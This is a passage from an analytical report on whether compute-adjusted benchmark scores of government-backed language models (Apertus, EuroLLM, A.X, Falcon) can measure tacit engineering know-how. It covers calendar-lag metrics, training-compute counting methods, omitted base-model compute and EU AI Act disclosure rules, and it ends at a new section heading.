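# Compute efficiency of national language models as a measure of tacit know-how

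## National models, tacit know-how and the trouble with calendar lag

A national model is a language model that a government helped to build by providing money, computing time or a public mandate. Examples include Apertus in Switzerland, Minerva in Italy and ALIA in Spain. Governments back such models partly because they fear that a foreign supplier could one day cut them off. None of these models comes close to the best commercial systems, so their sponsors need to work out whether their engineers lack computing power or the know-how to use it well. A ministry can fix a shortage of chips by buying more. But if its engineers get less out of each chip than engineers elsewhere do, a bigger budget may only produce a larger model that is still disappointing.

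Developers are usually compared by calendar lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of performance and another developer's model matching it. Lag doesn't show whether the later developer had less computation or less know-how. An alternative is to adjust a model's test scores for the computation used to train it, compare the result with that of a leading lab (a developer whose models are at or near the best available at the time), and treat the remaining gap as missing know-how. It is hard to establish whether that gap really is know-how.

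The answer matters to a growing number of programmes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 projects in 67 countries in August, up from one in January 2023. Only a minority of the 184 projects are models. Data centres and other infrastructure made up 80% of the projects started in the first half of 2026.

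Many of the model projects also build on somebody else's work. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) examines the 50 language-model projects that the index held in January; Chavez is one of the index's three compilers. Of the 40 projects that disclose how they build, 19 start from an existing open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), 17 train from scratch, and four do both. A team that adapts Meta's Llama benefits from Meta's computing budget and skill, so the finished model's score gives little evidence of what the team could do from scratch. Only training from scratch shows a developer's own efficiency. By August, projects that did so made up about 40% of all model projects, the highest share so far.

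### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS, while Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. That comparison overstates the difference in training and running costs, because many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion, called its active parameters, for any given token.

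Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have improved them. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, to suit people's preferences or to reason at length before answering.

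Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It increases with the number of active parameters, which raises the operations per token, and with the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public records on AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, took 4.0 × 10²⁴, about a fifth as much.

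A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. A single benchmark becomes less useful as models approach full marks, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch anchors the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. In the September 2026 version, GPT-4 scores 126 and R1 scores 140.

So R1 scored far higher on a fifth of the compute. Researchers found better methods in the 22 months between the two releases, and developers in general could use many of them. This shared algorithmic progress explains part of the gain, and another part may be particular to DeepSeek. Analysts make such comparisons using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor for how well the developer used it, relative to a stated reference. Any difference in skill would have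 to show up in the efficiency factor. Converting a test score into effective compute requires further assumptions.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Tacit know-how is skill that people have not written down or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how they did it. A cyclist can stay upright without knowing the physics of balance, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

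Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, looked for the same thing in laboratories. In the early 1970s several British groups were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that Canadian defence researchers had announced in 1970. The design had been published, but Collins reported in 1974 that no group had made one work from printed sources alone. Each group that succeeded had dealt personally with people who already had a working laser, and advice from a middleman who had never built one was not enough. Even the people with working lasers did not always know which features mattered. The length of certain electrical leads was critical, and some early builders had kept theirs short without realising that it mattered.

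The idea is harder to test with language models than with lasers. A laser either fires or doesn't, but almost any competent team with enough chips can now train a model that produces sensible text, so a lack of know-how would show up only as a somewhat worse model for the money. Secrecy can have the same effect. A leading lab may have its recipe for filtering training data written out in full in an internal document. That knowledge is not tacit, but outsiders still lack it, and their models are worse as a result. Collins's later paper on measurements of sapphire crystals lists deliberate concealment among the reasons experimental knowledge fails to spread.

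People who train models insist that tacit know-how is real. In *EU AI*, Stasenko and Langlais (2026) describe frontier model-building as a continuous practice. They argue that the skill fades as soon as a team stops exercising it, and that buying more chips won't bring it back. They run Pleias, a small European lab, so they have an interest in governments believing this, but they also give reasons. Developers now use existing models to curate the next model's data, build its practice environments and check its answers, they argue, and a newcomer with identical chips has no such models. They also say that Europe's public supercomputers are the one place where Europeans built up real expertise in training across many machines. If that is right, compute and know-how are not cleanly separate inputs, because developers need access to the machines to acquire the skill.

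*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, is the best historical evidence on which of the two holds developers back. Cottier looked at OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models and asked what had sped up or slowed down their spread. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and the first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, followed in May 2022. Access to compute appeared to be the main obstacle for developers of such models, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the ideas were public. Cottier estimated that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times.

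By the same estimates, copying GPT-3 cost much less than developing it. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, compared with about $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, the total was $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. OPT-175B also had a core team of 11 people rather than 25. Better chips explain part of the drop in cost. Cottier also credits published methods and open-source software with making the work technically easier.

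Cottier also sketched how skill and compute can substitute for each other. Strong engineers keep their chips busy and waste fewer runs. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, replicating GPT-3 would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, a developer could have failed more often and run less efficiently, and around four people with a combined two years of relevant experience would have been enough. By Rethink Priorities' figures, first-rate skill and hardware together reduce the compute budget roughly fivefold. Stasenko and Langlais would presumably object that this substitution no longer works, and they may be right, because training a GPT-3 copy in 2022 is a far simpler job than training a competitive model in 2026.

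### How Epoch measures the lag

Epoch AI has the most explicit method for measuring calendar lag. For each day, it takes the highest-scoring Chinese model released by then and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one index point of each other as equal. Epoch AI found that China trailed the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The high came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

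A related Epoch AI analysis compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and uses a looser definition of a tie. Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times and refits the index each time. If the open model beats the older closed one in at least 5% of the refits, it counts as having plausibly caught up. By this rule, the lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average to six months. Epoch adds that both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and leading labs do not always release their best models.

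Little of this evidence comes from national models. Outside China, the only plainly state-backed family that Epoch scores is Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and its latest entry dates from May 2024. Estimates for Europe therefore rely on Mistral, a private French company. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), puts Mistral's Magistral Medium 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. Epoch's newer scores suggest that the gap has grown. Mistral Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, scored 142.5 points. Under the rule that Epoch applies to China, its lag is measured from the date when the frontier moved more than one point above that score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 31 March 2025, which gives a lag of about 13 months. Without the one-point tolerance, the lag is measured from OpenAI's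 o1 in December 2024 and comes to more than 16 months.

Estimates of the lag vary even more for Kimi K3. When the model appeared in July 2026, Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. The evidence was a ranking by Artificial Analysis, in which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only two newer American models, the older of which, Claude Fable 5, was five weeks old. But Epoch AI scores K3 slightly below both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and by its China rule the lag at release was about 4.4 months. Near the frontier, where several strong models arrive within weeks of one another, a difference of a point or two between indices can change the estimated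 lag by months.

### What a lag in months mixes together

Even if the calendar lag were measured exactly, it would still combine at least two causes, which a little algebra can separate.

Write $C$ for a developer's training compute and $f$ for its efficiency factor, so that effective compute is $C \times f$. Assume that a model's performance depends on its effective compute and on nothing else. Let the leading lab's effective compute grow steadily, by $g$ powers of ten a year. The lag is then the number of years since the leading lab stood where the national developer stands today:

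$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\log_{10}\left(C_{\text{lead}}/C_{\text{nat}}\right) + \log_{10}\left(f_{\text{lead}}/f_{\text{nat}}\right)}{g}$$

In an invented example, a national programme has a hundredth of the leading lab's compute and gets a third as much out of each operation. Effective compute at the frontier grows by 1.1 powers of ten a year, roughly the result of quadrupling training compute annually while better methods triple the worth of each operation. The compute term is 2 and the efficiency term is 0.48. Their sum divided by 1.1 gives a lag of about 2.25 years, of which 1.8 years come from compute and only about five months from efficiency. A minister who hears that the programme is "more than two years behind" would therefore be wrong to conclude that its engineers are poor.

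Other programmes with quite different troubles would report the very same number:

| Compute, against the leading lab | Efficiency, against the leading lab | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times less | 3 times worse | 2.25 years |
| 300 times less | equal | 2.25 years |
| equal | 300 times worse | 2.25 years |
| 1,000 times less | 3.3 times better | 2.25 years |

Cases like the last row do occur. xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking four months later, and they score within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Kimi K2 Thinking about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for the two models to have used equal compute. Moonshot's calendar lag behind xAI was short despite the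 vast compute gap, so on this arithmetic the efficiency term must have strongly favoured Moonshot. That advantage may not all be due to Moonshot's engineers.

Calendar lag also depends on its denominator, the speed of the frontier. If the frontier speeds up, a given gap in effective compute takes fewer months to cross, so the lag shrinks even though the follower has gained no ground. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them. A model eight points short of the frontier is about seven months behind at the newer pace and 16 months behind at the older one. Anyone comparing a lag from 2024 with one from 2026 needs to check how fast the frontier was moving before reading the difference as progress or decline in a national programme.

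Timing also affects the efficiency term. If better methods triple efficiency in a year, as in the invented case, a team that fixes its recipe a year before release will show a threefold gap at release, even if it knew everything the leading lab knew when the run began. The team may have spent nine months waiting for a slot on a public supercomputer.

Some inputs are not named in either term. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, returning staff and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They make the split to work out how China would fare if American labs slowed down, but it also matters for measuring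 skill. A model that learned from a stronger model's answers gains points that did not come from its own compute, and those points appear in the formula as efficiency.

Europe is short of compute, funding and talent all at once. In the chapter that gives the lag of 6 to 12 months, Negele and colleagues also report that the EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 14% for China, that EU start-ups draw 6% of global AI venture funding, and that many of the best European researchers leave for better-funded American companies. The compute shares are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Each of these shortages could plausibly produce a lag of several months, so we can't tell from the lag alone how much each one contributes.

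### From a leftover gap to a claim about skill

Measuring performance per unit of compute is an attempt to divide it. The reasoning goes in three steps:

1. Count the training compute of the national model and of the leading model, on the same terms.
2. Assume that both developers can use the codified methods, meaning the techniques that papers, code or documentation describe well enough for an outsider to apply.
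3. Allow for compute and release date, and call whatever performance gap remains tacit know-how.

The remaining gap in step 3 is the efficiency residual. It is calculated by subtraction rather than observed directly, so it includes every mistake or omission in the earlier steps.

Step 1 is hard to carry out because the leading labs mostly do not publish their parameter and token counts, though national programmes often do. Epoch AI has no training compute figure for most recent Anthropic and Google models, and it marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. A threefold error in the leading lab's compute is as large as the whole skill gap in the invented case above.

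Step 2 was a fair description of 2020 to 2022, when Cottier found that most of the relevant insights were public. Cottier also estimated a 70% chance that the top three developers would become more closed. To the extent they have, an outside team may lack a method because a company kept it secret, rather than because the team lacks the skill to apply a public one. The residual doesn't show which is the cause, and the remedies differ. A team can build skill through practice, but getting a secret method takes a well-chosen hire or a leak.

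The argument depends most on step 3, which works only if the developers differ in nothing but skill, compute, date and codified methods. They plainly differ in other ways. A programme that exists to serve speakers of small languages may spend a large part of its compute on those languages. If its model is then tested in English, this method will make its engineers look incompetent. A programme that refuses to train on pirated books will also look slightly less skilled than one that trains on them.

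Collins had stronger evidence in the laser study than a residual provides. Collins knew which groups had failed and which had spent time with people who had a working laser, and could see that success went along with contact. Comparable evidence for language models would have to show that efficiency gaps close when experienced people move from one developer to another while data and published methods stay the same.

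Economists have been through a version of this argument already. In the 1950s they tried to explain the growth of American output by adding up the growth of labour and capital, and found that the inputs accounted for surprisingly little of it. In its simplest form the leftover is

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - \alpha\,\frac{\Delta K}{K} - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $\alpha$ capital's share of income. Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that $A$, which Solow called technical change, explained about seven-eighths of the rise in output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Solow used the term loosely, for anything that shifted output at given inputs, better schooling included. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large leftover a year earlier, was blunter and called it a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

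Better measurement explained part of the residual. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches adjusted their measures of capital and labour for the quality of workers and machines and for how intensively firms ran their equipment, and the residual for the post-war United States shrank almost to nothing. Edward Denison objected that they had corrected too much, above all for equipment use, and they later conceded part of the point. The resulting residual was smaller than Solow's but larger than their original estimate, and its size depended on how accurately economists measured the hours that machines ran.

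## Counting the training compute of national and leading models

Any error in the compute count ends up in the efficiency residual, so the counting method matters. Analysts estimate compute either from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

For most language models a short formula is enough:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

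Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is approximately the number of operations per active parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

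DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

The formula is a good approximation for ordinary pretraining. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the Swiss model, reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version, based on a short script that counts the operations in each part of the network. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 7% less. Most of the difference is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones in its window. Those comparisons use no parameters, so the formula misses them, and their number grows with the length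 of the window. Apertus used a short window of 4,096 tokens for its main training, and the gap would be bigger for a run with long windows throughout.

A smaller error in the opposite direction comes from the table that models use to turn each token into a list of numbers. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, but the table's contents count as parameters. For EuroLLM-22B, a model for all the official languages of the European Union, leaving the table out lowers the count by about 3%. Errors of this size should not change anyone's view of a national programme.

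### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. Keeping chips busy is partly a skill of its own, but when counting compute, utilisation is just the input that outsiders are least likely to know.

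SK Telecom built its A.X models under the South Korean government's sovereign AI project. Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to try both methods on one model. The company planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days. It assumed each chip would perform 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 39% of the peak, which gave a budget of 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The finished model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth less.

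The two figures agree fairly well, given that the budget was a plan. SK Telecom took its assumed chip speed from DeepSeek's published experience, and it later raised the number of chips to 1,536. The three training stages it lists add up to 9.26 trillion tokens rather than 10, which would lower the compute count to 1.8 × 10²⁴. The chips may have run slower than planned or stood idle for part of the time. A planned budget shows roughly how much compute a team had available, but the token count is better evidence of how much it used to train the model.

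The successor model, A.X K2, shows how much the chip method depends on utilisation. It also has 33 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a schedule of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would perform 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations at full utilisation. An outsider who guessed 40% utilisation would estimate 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, making SK Telecom look about 40% less efficient than it was.

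Peak speed can also mislead because it depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) estimated what Brazil or Mexico would need to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. They assumed the 8-bit peak and 55% utilisation. With those assumptions, about 350 H100s could train it in 90 days. DeepSeek itself reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining on a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. At that pace, a 90-day run needs more than 1,200 chips, so the study's price of 8 to 14 million dollars for an H100 cluster also looks too low.

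### The Thomson cross-check

The European Union has a legal interest in these counts, since its AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set out both methods, under the names "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". Thomson Reuters, the information company, applied them to a model that it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give the hardware-based count stage by stage, which few developers do:

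| Stage of Thomson-1.0-Large | Chip-hours | Assumed utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 1,000 | 66% | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, with grading by other models | 50,500 | 35% and 56% | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Total | 87,800 | | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The report names the architecture-based formula as a cross-check but does not calculate a result to compare with the hardware figure. The inputs for the first stage are available. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, and the continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, about a twelfth of the 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP calculated from the chips.

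The 85% utilisation figure looks like the weakest input. It is more than twice the share that SK Telecom assumed, and the Thomson team measured it on a smaller model and applied it to the large one. It may measure how much of the time the chips were busy, which can include time spent moving data while doing little arithmetic. But even at SK Telecom's 39%, the chip count would be more than five times the architecture count. For the two to match, utilisation would have to be about 7%, unless the run processed far more than 200 billion tokens.

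Both counts fall far below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't affect Thomson's position under it, but it would invalidate a comparison of skill. The architecture-based count is better for comparing skill in pretraining, because it measures the arithmetic the model needed and doesn't depend on an estimate of utilisation. Reinforcement learning is harder to count this way, because the model generates many trial answers before it trains on any of them, and other models may grade the results. Generating the answers takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Without a record of all that text, chip-hours are usually the only evidence of the compute used.

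### What the developers disclose

The table applies the first formula to publicly backed models trained from scratch, and then to three reference models with known inputs. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) is the source for the European model. The figures for Falcon-180B come from the Technology Innovation Institute's report on its Falcon series. The figures for the reference models come from DeepSeek, the Allen Institute for AI and Meta.

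| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens | Other evidence, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Developer's script gives 6.74 × 10²⁴; its 6 million chip-hours leave out failures and downtime |
| Falcon-180B, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Earlier experiments are not in the count |
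| A.X K1, South Korea | 33 billion of 519 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Planned budget of 2.55 × 10²⁴, based on an assumed chip speed |
| A.X K2, South Korea | 33 billion of 688 billion | about 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Planned chip time only; the utilisation has to be inferred |
| EuroLLM-22B, European Union | 22.6 billion | about 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | Compute that other developers' models spent writing training text is not in the count |
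| *DeepSeek-V3* | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining; experiments left out |
| *Olmo 3 32B* | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Token count rounded |
| *Llama 3.1 405B* | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta reports the same total |

Apertus, the Swiss model, used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so its weaker performance was not due to a smaller final training run. EuroLLM-22B used about a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's compute, too little to expect it to compete. The claim that Europe's public models "lack compute" relative to DeepSeek-V3 is therefore true of EuroLLM-22B but not of Apertus.

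Every national model here was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, used nearly 4 × 10²⁵. Newer leading models are not included because their developers have not published the inputs needed to calculate training compute.

### What the count leaves out

Each total in the table covers only the final training run that worked. The usual count leaves out the compute developers use for experiments, abandoned runs, post-training and generating data.

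Experiments can cost far more than the training run they lead to. Chen and colleagues put the chip cost of the final training run for Thomson-1.0-Large at under $450,000 and the total cost of development at about $40 million. The final run was therefore roughly 1% of the total, but this isn't its share of compute, because the total also includes staff, outside experts and research that the company can reuse. DeepSeek warned that the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek-V3, less than $6 million, excluded its earlier research and trial runs.

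This omission matters more than any other for measuring know-how. Suppose a leading lab runs a thousand small experiments, finds a better recipe and then uses it once. Its final run will look very efficient. A national team with the compute for only ten experiments will look less efficient, and an analyst who counts only final runs will attribute the whole difference to skill, though part of it comes from the compute the lab used for its experiments. Knowledge gained from experiments is still knowledge, but a ministry could gain some of it by buying more chips.

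The compute used in abandoned work is easier to estimate when a team reports that work openly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried switching the smaller Swiss model, with 8 billion parameters, to 8-bit arithmetic after about 8 trillion tokens, which raised throughput by 26%. After 300 billion more tokens, the model's errors had grown noticeably, and they went back to the earlier version. By the first formula, the detour used about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of that model's training compute, and the official token count doesn't include it.

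Post-training used to be small enough to ignore, and for some national models it still is. EuroLLM-22B was trained on 10.6 million example conversations, with five passes over the set. If the examples average a thousand tokens, that adds a little over 1% to the pretraining total. But for Thomson, post-training took nearly 60% of the chip-hours. A comparison of finished chatbots that counts only pretraining therefore favours whichever developer used more compute for reinforcement learning. Comparing base models avoids most of this problem.

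Generating synthetic data, meaning training text produced by a model, adds fairly little compute. It takes about two operations per active parameter per token, compared with six for training. A model with 33 billion active parameters could generate a trillion tokens with about 7 × 10²² FLOP, some 3% of A.X K1's total. This figure excludes the compute used to train the generating model. SK Telecom made new synthetic data for A.X K2 partly with "stronger open-source models", which their own developers had used compute to train. The discussion of data and borrowed outputs covers what a model gains from training on such data.

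The EU's definition of training compute is broader than the one in most technical reports. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes Recital 111 of the AI Act, under which the cumulative total covers "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". A developer can therefore honestly report different totals for the same model in a technical report and a legal filing.

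### When the base model goes uncounted

Training compute counts omit the most when a team starts from someone else's model, as about half of the national projects that disclose their method do.

Thomson is a company's model rather than a government's, but it is the best illustration because it is unusually well documented. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmarks, which lean heavily towards law, Thomson-1.0-Large averages 78.5, one point below Claude Opus 4.8. Its reported training compute is 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than that of EuroLLM-22B. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Thomson Reuters nearly matched one of the world's best developers with the compute of a modest academic project.

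Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London made Snowdon-1.0-Large by adjusting the same Qwen model to change how it handles politically contested topics. The work took 210 chip-hours and 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train EuroLLM-22B. Snowdon averages 73.6 on those benchmarks, ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 71.9. Counting only the compute for the adjustment is even more misleading here, because Snowdon's quality comes mostly from Qwen's original training.

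Qwen3.5-397B, untouched, already averages 73.0. Alibaba said that it trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.5, the base model took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sums then look like this:

| Model | Compute added to the base | Compute with the base included | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | none | about 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.0 |
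| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | about 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.6 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 78.5 |

Leaving out the base model's training compute overstates Thomson's efficiency by a factor of about 9 and Snowdon's by a factor of about 7,000. It makes a team look more skilled when it starts from a better model and trains that model less.

Including the base model's training compute corrects the compute figure, but most of the credit for the score still belongs to Alibaba. Thomson Reuters can claim the gain of 5.5 points. To judge whether that gain is a good result, one would need to compare it with that of another team that started from the same Qwen model with a similar budget. A ministry that funds an adapted model should ask for the unmodified base model's score on the same tests and the amount of compute its own team added.

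Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can neither find nor estimate that compute, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The compute Thomson added is around an eighth of the rough estimate for Qwen3.5, well under a third, but about 14 times the fixed cutoff. Whether Thomson takes on a provider's duties could therefore depend on how much Alibaba discloses.

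### Estimates for the leading labs

For the leading labs, analysts mostly have to work from outside estimates, and the quality of the evidence varies from model to model.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimated the compute for Llama 3.1 405B from the published parameter and token counts, and for GPT-4 from the chips used and the length of the training run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is wide, but the estimate doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

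For several other models, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve linking compute to score, using models whose compute was known. It then read off the compute matching the unknown model's score on each curve and took the median as its estimate. Because methods improve over time, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

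Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. That error is tolerable for Epoch's purpose of finding models above a threshold, but Epoch calls such estimates "fairly speculative".

For measuring efficiency they are useless, however small the average error. Suppose a score depends on effective compute, $C \times f$, as before. The curve assumes that the unknown model has the efficiency of the reference models, $f_{\text{ref}}$, so the estimate is

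$$\hat{C} = \frac{C \times f}{f_{\text{ref}}}$$

An analyst who now divides the model's effective compute by this estimate, to find out how efficient the lab was, gets

$$\hat{f} = \frac{C \times f}{\hat{C}} = f_{\text{ref}}$$

The lab's true efficiency cancels out, so every lab whose compute is estimated with this method will look as skilled as the reference group, apart from noise. If Anthropic got three times as much out of each operation as the others, the method would put its compute at three times the true figure and show no efficiency advantage.

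This happened in Epoch's own check. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴, because the model scored unusually well for its compute and the curve matches higher scores to more compute. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, from the least efficient family that Epoch admitted to the reference group, was too low, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

One estimate can also inherit circularity from another. Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores to infer the training compute of reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering and may follow a different curve. It instead estimated Claude Opus 4's compute at 1.5 × 10²⁶ from model size and likely scale, and marks the figure as speculative. That estimate relies partly on the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was inferred from benchmark scores, though a remark by Anthropic's chief executive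 about that model's cost offers some independent support. Epoch gives no number for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anyone comparing efficiency therefore has to check where each compute figure came from and drop those inferred from scores. That leaves developers that publish their inputs, such as DeepSeek, Meta and the Allen Institute. They are sound reference points, but only some have been leading labs, and none can stand in for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI today.

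### Who has to disclose, and to whom

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the missing figures in their technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

This file is not public. Providers must give it on request to the Commission's AI Office and to the competent authorities of the member states, which must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive the separate information listed in Annex XII, which does not include training compute. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, but it covers data rather than compute.

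The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the additional obligations, which include risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission is to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Outsiders may be able to infer from a listing that a model's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but not by how much. Even that inference is uncertain, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

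Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also created a reporting rule in the United States, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. A project like Apertus, which publishes its compute in detail, including the script, may therefore have no obligation to record it for the regulator, while OpenAI and Anthropic must record theirs. A research ministry that wants to compare its engineers with those at the two companies can look up the companies' figures only if its government has made it a competent authority under the Act, and even then it could not publish them.

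## Turning benchmark scores into effective compute

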